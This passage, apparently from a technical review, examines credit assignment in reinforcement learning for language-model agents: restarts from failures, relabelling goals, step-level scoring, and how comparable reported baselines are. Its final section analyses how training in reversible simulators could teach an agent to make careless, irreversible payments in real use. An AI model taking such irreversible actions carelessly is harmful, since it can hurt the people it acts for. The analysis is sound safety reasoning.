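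With the same expert data and number of runs, EEF reached a success rate of 58.4% in WebShop, compared with 53.6% for training on successes only. The headline result of 62.0% also used trajectories from GPT-3.5 and 11 runs per task in each round instead of six. EEF had similar leads with a smaller WebShop training set (46.8% against 41.4%) and in ScienceWorld, a text game of simple science experiments (68.5% against 62.5%). Selecting the right parts of the failures matters, because imitating all of GPT-4's WebShop trajectories, including failures, gave only 37.2%.

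EEF's rule can miss good steps because it relies on single runs. Suppose a segment of the expert's trajectory raises the smaller agent's chance of success from 0.30 to 0.50. The restart after that segment fails half the time, and EEF then finds no evidence for the segment in that round. If a segment changes nothing and the agent's chance of success stays at 0.50, the restart before it succeeds and the one after it fails with probability 0.25, which makes the segment look harmful. The opposite result is equally likely and makes the segment look useful. Later rounds give both good and useless segments another chance to look useful.

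The spacing of the restart points causes further errors. Expert trajectories in ScienceWorld average about 20 steps, so the restart points are three steps apart, and EEF keeps or rejects a good step together with its neighbours. In WebShop, where expert trajectories average about eight steps, EEF restarts after each of the first five and doesn't test the last three. When the agent fails from one restart point and succeeds from the next, EEF can keep every step up to the later point, including mistakes. If the agent already solves a task from the beginning, EEF can keep only the expert steps that are part of a recovery.

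### Branching from the agent's own attempts

An agent can also restart from its own failures while it trains. *SPROUT* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for software tasks, saving the files and the agent's context after every step. Each training group consists of two attempts from the beginning and three branches from each. If both initial attempts fail, the same model reads them together with feedback such as the list of failing tests, picks states to resume from, and writes the first step of each branch. The agent then continues without help. One successful branch gives a learning signal to a group that would otherwise have none.

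A 27-billion-parameter Qwen model trained this way averaged 63.0% on three coding benchmarks, compared with 49.1% after ordinary GRPO and 49.8% before training. Each training step also took 39.5% less time because the branches reused earlier work. The model also learned from branches that began with advice based on the tests, so better credit for individual steps can't explain the whole gain.

Mukherjee, Carleton and colleagues (2026), in *TreeHCA*, choose where to branch by using the signal behind TRACE, scoring each step by how much it changes the average log-probability of the correct answer's tokens. Their agents answer questions by searching Wikipedia. After the first attempts at a question, a program works as follows:

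1. It looks for steps with a score below −0.14 and returns to the states just before the worst of them.
2. At each of these states, the agent tries two alternative steps, and the program scores both.
3. The program picks one at random, with probability proportional to e^score, and the agent finishes the task from there. The original continuation stays in the tree.

Credit is then computed backwards from the finished attempts. Each finished attempt gets its reward relative to the group, as in GRPO. A step with one continuation gets the same credit as that continuation. A step with several gets a weighted average of their credits, with weights proportional to e^(−score). Because higher scores get smaller weights, the average compensates for the program's preference for high-scoring alternatives, which would otherwise make the agent look better than it is.

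One training question was which team the basketball player Juwan Howard beat to win his first NBA Finals. Two attempts shared the same first three searches. In one, the agent then immediately answered "San Antonio Spurs", which was wrong. In the other, it searched for the Miami Heat's opponent in 2012 and found the right answer, the Oklahoma City Thunder. Plain GRPO would apply the full penalty to the three shared searches in the failed attempt.

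To see what TreeHCA does, suppose the two results are worth −1 and +1, and that e^score is 0.5 for the hasty answer and 2 for the extra search. The weights are then 80% and 20%, and the shared searches receive

0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × (+1) = −0.6

This is better than −1, but an equal average would be 0. The inverse weights are too harsh here because the agent produced the hasty answer itself. The program did not select that answer for a high score, and it branched there because the score was low. Mukherjee and colleagues prove that a similar correction is exact within a set of sampled alternatives, but the proof doesn't extend to trees that also contain the original steps, for which they rely on experiments.

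In a single run on HotpotQA, a 4-billion-parameter model trained with TreeHCA answered 51.8% of questions correctly, compared with 47.5% when trained without branches. Branching at random states with the same credit rule reached 49.0%, and branching where the model was uncertain reached 51.2%. On a wider set of questions that require several facts, TreeHCA averaged 48.5% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 0.75 points, compared with 47.6% for the closest competitor. Training with TreeHCA took 9% longer than with that competitor.

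### Which tasks allow restarts

A valid restart must restore the agent's environment as well as the conversation. *Belayer*, a 2026 paper on recovering interrupted training, defines the saved state as the model's text log together with the matching files and running programs. If a developer restores only the text, the agent may try to use a package that is no longer installed. Liu, Wang and colleagues save the whole disk and forbid background programs, so nothing important is left in memory when a step ends. Their method would not work for tasks that require the agent to keep a server running.

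Simulators are the easiest environments to restore to an earlier state. *OPTS-TTPO*, a 2026 paper on tree search, restores Atari games exactly, including the state of the random-number generator. Tasks that involve searching a fixed collection of documents are nearly as easy, because the conversation contains almost all of the state. If an environment has no save function, a program can reset it and repeat the earlier actions. *Travel Back To Move Forward* (Ye, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier system, GA-Rollback, that restores states this way. Replay takes time and works only if the same actions always have the same results.

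Live websites don't meet that condition. Zhang points out that pages change between visits, calls to outside services time out, and users reply unpredictably. Some actions, such as sending an email or paying a bill, also have effects that restoring the agent's machine can't undo. Developers can avoid some of these problems by training on private copies of websites. *Planarian*, a 2026 paper on managing agent state, describes a system that saves and restores remote state as well as local files.

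After a restore, *Planarian* lets the agent remember its abandoned attempts, and the agents of Ye and colleagues carry forward notes on what went wrong. This helps an agent finish the task, but it makes comparing the attempts a less reliable way to measure the effect of one step. If the next attempt succeeds, the reason may be the different action or the memories and notes.

### Contrasting whole failures with successes

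When restarts are impossible, a developer can still train on the recorded failures. *Trial and Error* (Song, Yin and colleagues, 2024) introduced ETO, which pairs each failed trajectory with a better expert trajectory for the same task. It then trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization, which makes the expert trajectory more likely relative to the failed one.

The log-probability of a trajectory is the sum of the log-probabilities of its actions, so the comparison lowers the probability of every action in the failed trajectory. Song and colleagues acknowledge that this means "assuming that the agent generates wrong actions right from the beginning". The exception is when both trajectories start with exactly the same actions, because the two updates to those actions then cancel. Opening the right file would therefore go unpenalized only if the agent and the expert had worded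 their reasoning identically.

Even this crude contrast improved performance. Starting from a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model that had learned to imitate the expert, ETO raised the average reward from 63.1 to 67.4 out of 100 in WebShop and from 53.0 to 65.0 on unfamiliar ScienceWorld tasks. But the benefit depends on the setting. In experiments by Lan and colleagues, where agents learned only whether they had won or lost, ETO reached 42.0% in WebShop, below the 46.4% for simply imitating GPT-4's successes.

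Song and colleagues also tried comparing single steps. They followed the expert's trajectory up to some point, let the agent choose the next action, and judged that action by the final reward. With the same training settings, the average reward in WebShop fell to 8.3. With much gentler settings it was 62.8, slightly lower than before this training. They suspect that the final reward measured an action's quality too inaccurately. Labels for single steps can therefore be worse than labels for whole trajectories if each label depends on a noisy result.

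### Giving a failure a different goal

A trajectory that fails at one task may be a correct solution to another. Hindsight experience replay (Andrychowicz et al., 2017) replaces the goal an agent missed with one it reached. *AgentHER* (Ding, 2026) applies this idea to language-model agents. Suppose an agent compares seven suppliers and the best one is slightly over the price limit. The attempt fails, but it would be a good answer to a request for a comparison without that limit.

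AgentHER first discards attempts with serious reasoning errors or nothing worth saving. A language model then lists what the agent achieved and writes a new request that the trajectory satisfies. A second model, from a different developer, checks that the request and trajectory match. The actions stay the same, and the agent doesn't have to run again. Processing 3,000 failures from WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, cost $2.98 and produced 2,144 new training examples.

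Ding trained four models on these examples together with ordinary successes and tested them on new tasks. Compared with training on successes alone, success rates rose by 7.6 to 11.4 percentage points across WebArena and ToolBench, a benchmark of tool-use tasks. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model went from 17.8% to 26.5% on WebArena, while ETO reached 21.0%. Part of the gain came from simply having more training data, since the same model still reached 20.4% when Ding attached random goals to the failures.

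Wrong labels still do harm, because they teach the agent that an unsuccessful attempt fulfilled the user's request. Human annotators checked samples of the relabelled WebArena data:

| Checks on the new goals | Wrong labels | Success rate after training |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | 2.9% | 26.5% |
| One model | 5.9% | 25.7% |
| No confidence filter | 15.0% | 22.3% |

The 2.9% figure comes from four wrong labels in a sample of 137, so the true rate could be more than twice as high. Stricter checking also discards valid labels, since the annotators considered more than a third of the rejected ones valid. *Improving Language Agents through BREW*, a 2025 paper on learning from experience, describes a system that runs the agent again on the relabelled task. This can produce new behaviour to learn from, but it requires access to the environment.

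Relabelling also does not separate good steps from bad ones. A new goal for the failed repair might be to find the relevant file and write a script that reproduces the bug. The first two steps fit that goal, but training would also reinforce the wrong edit and the irrelevant test, which are still in the trajectory. AgentHER also creates preference pairs in which the same trajectory is right for the new goal and wrong for the old one. For the original bug report, these pairs discourage the whole attempt, including opening the right file.

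## Whether finer credit produces better agents

Most of the methods described so far beat GRPO in the papers that introduced them. The size of the improvement is harder to determine because plain GRPO's scores vary widely between papers.

### The same baseline in two papers

Feng and colleagues tested GiGPO on ALFWorld and WebShop. Cheng and colleagues later tested GraphGPO on the same benchmarks, with the same two Qwen2.5 models and groups of eight attempts. They also retrained GRPO and GiGPO for comparison. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed. In cells with two figures, the first is for GiGPO with division by the standard deviation and the second is without it.

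| Model and method | ALFWorld, Feng and colleagues | ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues | WebShop, Feng and colleagues | WebShop, Cheng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GRPO | 72.8 | 77.86 | 56.8 | 71.35 |
| 1.5B, GiGPO | 86.7 / 86.1 | 90.88 | 65.0 / 67.4 | 73.83 |
| 1.5B, GraphGPO | – | 92.71 | – | 78.65 |
| 7B, GRPO | 77.6 | 83.33 | 66.1 | 75.00 |
| 7B, GiGPO | 90.8 / 90.2 | 94.27 | 72.8 / 75.2 | 78.38 |
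| 7B, GraphGPO | – | 95.31 | – | 80.31 |

With the smaller model, GRPO completed 56.8% of WebShop tasks in Feng and colleagues' paper and 71.35% in Cheng and colleagues' paper. The main difference is what the agent could see. Cheng and colleagues used a version of WebShop that describes buttons and other interactive elements, and they allowed longer prompts. These changes coincided with a gain of 14.6 points for GRPO, more than the 10.6 points Feng and colleagues gained by replacing GRPO with GiGPO, for which they first reported 67.4%. In ALFWorld, Cheng and colleagues added the agent's location and the objects it was holding.

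GiGPO's lead over GRPO on ALFWorld was similar in both papers, at 13.9 points in the first and 13.0 in the second for the smaller model. On WebShop, the lead shrank from 8.2 points to 2.5. Perhaps the original agents failed partly because they lacked information, and step scores compensated for some of the missing information, but neither paper tests this.

Cheng and colleagues copied the PPO scores from the first paper instead of running PPO again. For the 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, the same PPO score of 80.4% is higher than GRPO's in the first paper and lower than GRPO's in the second.

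Later papers can have the same problem. *Back to the Definition* (2026) introduces GRAFT, which also estimates step advantages from a graph of the attempts. With the 1.5-billion-parameter model, it reports WebShop leads of 25.5 points over GRPO, 17.3 over GiGPO and 3.6 over GraphGPO. If the GRPO and GiGPO scores come from Feng and colleagues and the GraphGPO score comes from Cheng and colleagues, all three leads imply the same GRAFT score, about 82.3%. If GRAFT ran in the newer environment, its lead would be about 11 points over the retrained GRPO and 8.5 over the retrained GiGPO.

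### Luck, tuning and extra attempts

Cheng and colleagues averaged most of their results over three random seeds, but varied the seed only during testing. Their error ranges therefore measure how much one trained model's score varies between tests, not how much the score might change if the model were trained again.

The test sets are also small. The ALFWorld percentages are consistent with a set of 128 tasks, so GraphGPO's 1.8-point lead over GiGPO for the smaller model amounts to about two tasks per test. With 128 tasks, the standard error of the difference is roughly 3 points. GiGPO's 13-point lead over GRPO is much harder to attribute to the choice of test tasks.

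Cheng and colleagues also tried five values of GraphGPO's ω, which controls how quickly credit shrinks with distance, on WebShop. The success rate ranged from 75.00% to 78.65%, and the main results use the best value. With the worst value, GraphGPO's lead over GiGPO falls from 4.8 points to 1.2. Feng and colleagues fixed the weight of GiGPO's step score at 1 without tuning it.

Changing how the agent collects attempts can matter as much as changing the credit method. When Cheng and colleagues replaced groups in which every attempt had the same result, GiGPO's success rate on WebShop rose from 73.83% to 81.25%, which is higher than GraphGPO's 78.65% without replacement. With replacement, GraphGPO reached 85.68%. Replacement requires extra attempts, since the program may resample up to ten times.

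Finer credit may reduce the number of attempts needed for training. On WebShop, GraphGPO reached 74.06% with groups of four attempts, while GRPO reached 71.35% with groups of eight. GraphGPO also learned faster on ALFWorld, where it matched GRPO's performance on validation tasks about 110 iterations earlier in a 150-iteration run.

### What a fair comparison needs

Zhang checked what 42 papers on credit assignment reported about their experiments. Forty included a baseline that scores whole attempts, and 39 tested the effect of removing or changing the credit method. But only 19 fully matched the model, data and budget between methods, and another 21 partly matched them. Ten papers repeated the training, seven repeated only the evaluation, and 21 reported no uncertainty. Only 21 gave a direct figure for their method's overhead.

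Zhang declined to rank methods across these 42 papers because the gaps in what they report are too large. The papers are not a random sample, and a missing detail does not mean that a method fails. A valid comparison would change only how credit is assigned and hold constant the model, data, optimizer, number of attempts, environment version and scoring program. It would also need several training runs, since a single run can do well by chance.

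When a method restarts the agent partway through a task, it is easy to overlook how many attempts it makes. GRPO might improve as much if it used the same compute for more complete attempts. Zhang found no paper with a systematic answer, but suspects that finer credit becomes the better use of compute as tasks get longer.

*Targeting Pivotal Decisions for Credit Assignment in Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (Jung, Ramesh and colleagues, 2026) included this comparison. Its method, PROVER, uses a language model to compare successful and failed attempts at the same task and pick a short stretch of a successful one that may have made the difference. PROVER then restarts the agent from just before and just after that stretch to measure the stretch's effect on the success rate. If the rate rises, PROVER adds the increase to the GRPO score of the steps in that stretch.

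PROVER had the best average across ALFWorld, WebShop and a search task of all the methods tested, including a version of GRPO given extra attempts so that it had as many as PROVER. It improved on ordinary GRPO by 9.91% with a 2-billion-parameter model and by 7.12% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These gains are relative, so a 10% improvement would raise a success rate from 70% to 77%.

PROVER leaves the scores of failed attempts unchanged. Its gains come from giving more credit to decisive steps in successful attempts, so they are not evidence that recovering good steps from failures helps. The same is true of HCAPO, which gives every step of a failed attempt the same score.

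A method that scores steps also adds new information, which alone might explain an improvement. *Enhancing Bug-Exposing Test Generation via Step-Level Credit Assignment and Self-Distillation* (2026) separates this effect from that of finer credit. Its models write tests that should expose a bug and also state the correct output. Models trained with ordinary GRPO did both in 25.17% of cases, compared with 27.69% when each reasoning step received credit from its own score.

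The researchers also combined the step scores into one score for the whole attempt. Using the average or the last score did worse than GRPO, while using the product or the minimum did better than GRPO but worse than keeping the scores separate. Assigning credit to the right step therefore helped somewhat in itself, though the total gain was only 2.5 points. These were reasoning steps, and the result may not hold for actions in an environment.

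### Removing the score for the whole attempt

GiGPO and GraphGPO both keep GRPO's score for the whole attempt, although it penalizes good steps in failed attempts. Removing the whole-attempt score could help if the step scores were accurate and covered every step.

Feng and colleagues report that removing it from GiGPO led to a "substantial drop across all tasks", and attribute this to the loss of a stable signal about the attempt as a whole. Removing the step score instead also hurt, most of all on WebShop and the harder household chores. Cheng and colleagues repeated the first test and got a different result:

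| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop | Sokoban |
|---|---|---|---|
| GiGPO | 90.88 | 73.83 | 76.92 |
| GiGPO, step score only | 91.41 | 73.18 | 62.5 |
| GraphGPO | 92.71 | 78.65 | 86.98 |
| GraphGPO, step score only | 91.67 | 75.00 | 83.07 |

GiGPO's score barely changed on ALFWorld and WebShop but fell 14 points on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. Cheng and colleagues write that both methods got worse on all three benchmarks, but their figures show that GiGPO improved slightly on ALFWorld.

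The richer observations may explain the disagreement. In the original ALFWorld, GiGPO could treat different situations as the same state, as in the earlier example of the egg and the countertop. A score for the whole attempt would offset some of those errors. Once the observation includes what the agent is holding, the step scores should be more reliable on their own. Nobody has tested this explanation by running both versions side by side.

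Sokoban scores also vary between papers. Feng and colleagues reported 81.0% for GiGPO, which would reduce GraphGPO's lead from 10 points to 6.

### Better attempts without better steps

A higher success rate does not show that an agent makes better decisions at each step. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, measured the two separately. They trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, mainly with GRPO, on four tasks:

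- In FrozenLake, the agent finds its way across a grid to a goal in up to 70 steps.
- In DeepCoder-MT, it submits a program, reads the results of unit tests and revises the program, up to ten times.
- In BFCL, it makes a series of tool calls in up to 24 steps.
- In InterCode-SQL, it works out a database query in up to ten steps.

The prompt always included the step limit and the number of steps left. A task counted as solved if at least one of eight attempts succeeded within the limit. The table gives the results for the larger model, first with a quarter of the normal limit and then with the full limit. The last column gives the results for BudgetMix, a training change that Zhu and colleagues propose.

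| Task | Before training | GRPO | GiGPO | PPO | GRPO with BudgetMix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 34.0 / 58.5 | 31.9 / 78.0 | 34.6 / 71.5 | 40.4 / 85.0 | 40.8 / 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT | 42.8 / 56.8 | 31.5 / 66.5 | 28.7 / 58.7 | 34.5 / 64.8 | 45.5 / 66.8 |
| BFCL | 4.8 / 37.8 | 3.8 / 45.0 | 5.6 / 43.5 | 7.0 / 48.0 | 10.5 / 47.2 |
| InterCode-SQL | 29.8 / 40.8 | 27.0 / 49.4 | 22.8 / 45.6 | 26.5 / 45.0 | 33.1 / 50.4 |

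GRPO improved the model on all four tasks with the full step limit, but with a quarter of that limit, the trained model did worse than the original on all four. Some FrozenLake and BFCL problems become impossible with so few steps, but that cannot explain the drop on the two programming tasks, where a single correct submission is enough.

Zhu and colleagues judged single steps on the two tasks where a program can grade them. On FrozenLake, they calculated the best-case value of each move within the remaining steps, with γ = 0.95. On DeepCoder-MT, they measured the share of unit tests that each submitted program passed. They took equal numbers of states from attempts by the original 4-billion-parameter model and its trained version, sampled 16 actions from each model in every state, and compared the averages.

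They then repeated the comparison just after an error. On FrozenLake, the error was a random move that took the agent further from the goal. On DeepCoder-MT, it was a smaller model's change to the program that made it pass fewer tests.

| Measure | DeepCoder-MT | FrozenLake |
|---|---|---|
| States where the trained model chose the better step | 46.8% | 42.8% |
| The same, just after an error | 67.3% | 65.7% |
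| Original model's success rate after an error | 22.9% | 38.6% |
| Trained model's success rate after an error | 38.5% | 51.3% |

The trained model was therefore no better than the original at choosing a typical step, but much better at recovering from a mistake. This also held for errors the models made themselves. In 191 BFCL attempts with a faulty tool call, the trained model corrected the fault in its next action 41.4% of the time, compared with 27.2% for the original. The trained model's steps were relatively weak early in an attempt and improved later.

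Zhu and colleagues also tracked both measures during training on DeepCoder-MT. The average reward for whole attempts rose by 0.331, while average step quality fell by 0.097. They measured step quality on a fixed set of 512 states from the original model's attempts, so the trained model may rarely reach some of those states.

Step quality can fall even if training did not reinforce the wrong steps, because the measures used for DeepCoder-MT and FrozenLake set a higher standard for each step than the training rewards did. In DeepCoder-MT, an incomplete first program can be a sensible way to get test results when nine more submissions remain. The training reward did not require early programs to be good, just as the reward for Kevin's first kernel depended partly on the later ones. On FrozenLake, the discounted best-case value penalizes every detour, whereas GRPO's reward did not penalize detours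 as long as the agent arrived in time.

Zhu and colleagues suggest that training mainly teaches the model to combine ordinary steps into long successful attempts. On a benchmark of command-line tasks, the original model assigned the trained model's commands only somewhat lower probability than its own. Yet the trained model assigned its own successful attempts a far higher probability than the original model did. This is weak evidence for their explanation, because the second measurement also includes the model's written reasoning. A retrained model will usually assign its own text a higher probability than the old model does, whatever the training taught it.

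### Where finer credit helped

Finer credit improved performance on FrozenLake under tight step limits. With a quarter of the steps, the 4-billion-parameter model solved 30.3% of tasks before training, 28.7% after GRPO, 38.4% after GiGPO and 38.5% after PPO. Rewards based on the exact value of each move also helped. GiGPO even improved single steps there, in ordinary states and after errors.

On BFCL, the same model solved 3.0% of tasks before training. After training with a quarter of the steps, it solved 2.5% with GRPO, 3.4% with GiGPO and 4.2% with PPO. No program can calculate the exact value of a tool call in this benchmark. Zhu and colleagues also tried step scores from GPT-5.6-Sol, a much stronger model, but these did not give consistently good guidance either. On DeepCoder-MT, identical states are rare because programs differ, and GiGPO did not reliably improve single steps.

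With the 8-billion-parameter model and the full step limit, GiGPO scored below GRPO on all four tasks. One cause may be that Zhu and colleagues matched states only if they had the same content and the same number of steps left. Two attempts that reach the same square at different times therefore cannot be compared at that square. With so few matches, GiGPO should behave more like GRPO, but that alone would not make it score lower. The results also have no error ranges, so some of the difference may be due to chance in training.

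GiGPO fell behind GRPO in Tao and colleagues' search experiments and, even without discounting, did no better than GRPO in Ma and colleagues' AppWorld experiments with a 35-billion-parameter model. Both groups designed step rewards that beat GRPO. GiGPO's largest gains are on ALFWorld, where states often recur and the same action usually has the same result. Better credit can still help larger models on other tasks, but only if it is based on a measure that suits the task. None of these experiments approaches the scale at which leading developers train their agents.

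### Training with different step limits

BudgetMix changes the step limit during training and keeps the credit method the same. Each group of attempts gets a random limit of 10%, 20%, and so on up to 100% of the normal one. The prompt includes this limit, and an attempt that runs out of steps earns no reward. Developers can combine BudgetMix with GRPO, GiGPO, or PPO.

Across these three algorithms, both model sizes and all four tasks, BudgetMix raised success rates by an average of 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full step limit, 5.3 at half and 4.0 at three quarters. At the full limit, average gains per task ranged from 1.0 to 1.6 points. Step quality held steady or improved slightly during training, whereas it fell with a fixed limit.

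GRPO with BudgetMix still gives every step of an attempt the same credit, so the weak early steps were not only a credit-assignment problem. A poor first program does little harm when the agent always has ten submissions. If the agent sometimes has only one, a poor program means failure, so the final score directly reflects the quality of that step. Shorter attempts also have fewer steps that could receive the wrong credit.

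Like discounting, BudgetMix encourages the agent to finish early, but it does not reduce the reward for a long attempt that stays within its limit. Because the agent is given the limit, it can learn to finish faster only when the limit requires it. Part of the improvement may come from practice, since the other agents had never trained with a short limit before Zhu and colleagues tested them with one.

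### When a mistake cannot be undone

An agent that succeeds by correcting its mistakes is a poor choice for tasks where some actions can't be undone. Zhu and colleagues raise this concern about financial transactions and database operations, but did not test it directly. Training could make such an agent more dangerous even while its measured success rate improves.

Suppose an agent sends 6% of payments to the wrong account and reverses half of these errors. After training, it sends 10% to the wrong account but reverses 90% of these errors. Uncorrected errors fall from 3% to 1% of payments in a simulator that allows reversals, but rise from 6% to 10% if the bank does not allow them.

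More accurate step credit would not prevent this if the agent trained in the simulator. A wrong payment that the agent nearly always reverses has only a slightly negative advantage, and by best-case value it may lose no value. Both measures would be accurate for the simulator, but an agent trained on either would still learn to be careless with real money.

Actions that will be final in use therefore have to be final in the training environment too. For example, the attempt could end in failure as soon as the agent sends money to the wrong account. Even a single score at the end would then penalize the error in full, and finer credit could help the agent identify the payment as the cause. A short step limit has a similar effect when it leaves no time for a reversal. But BudgetMix also trains the agent with long limits and gives it the number of steps remaining, so the agent could learn to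 be careful only when time is short.
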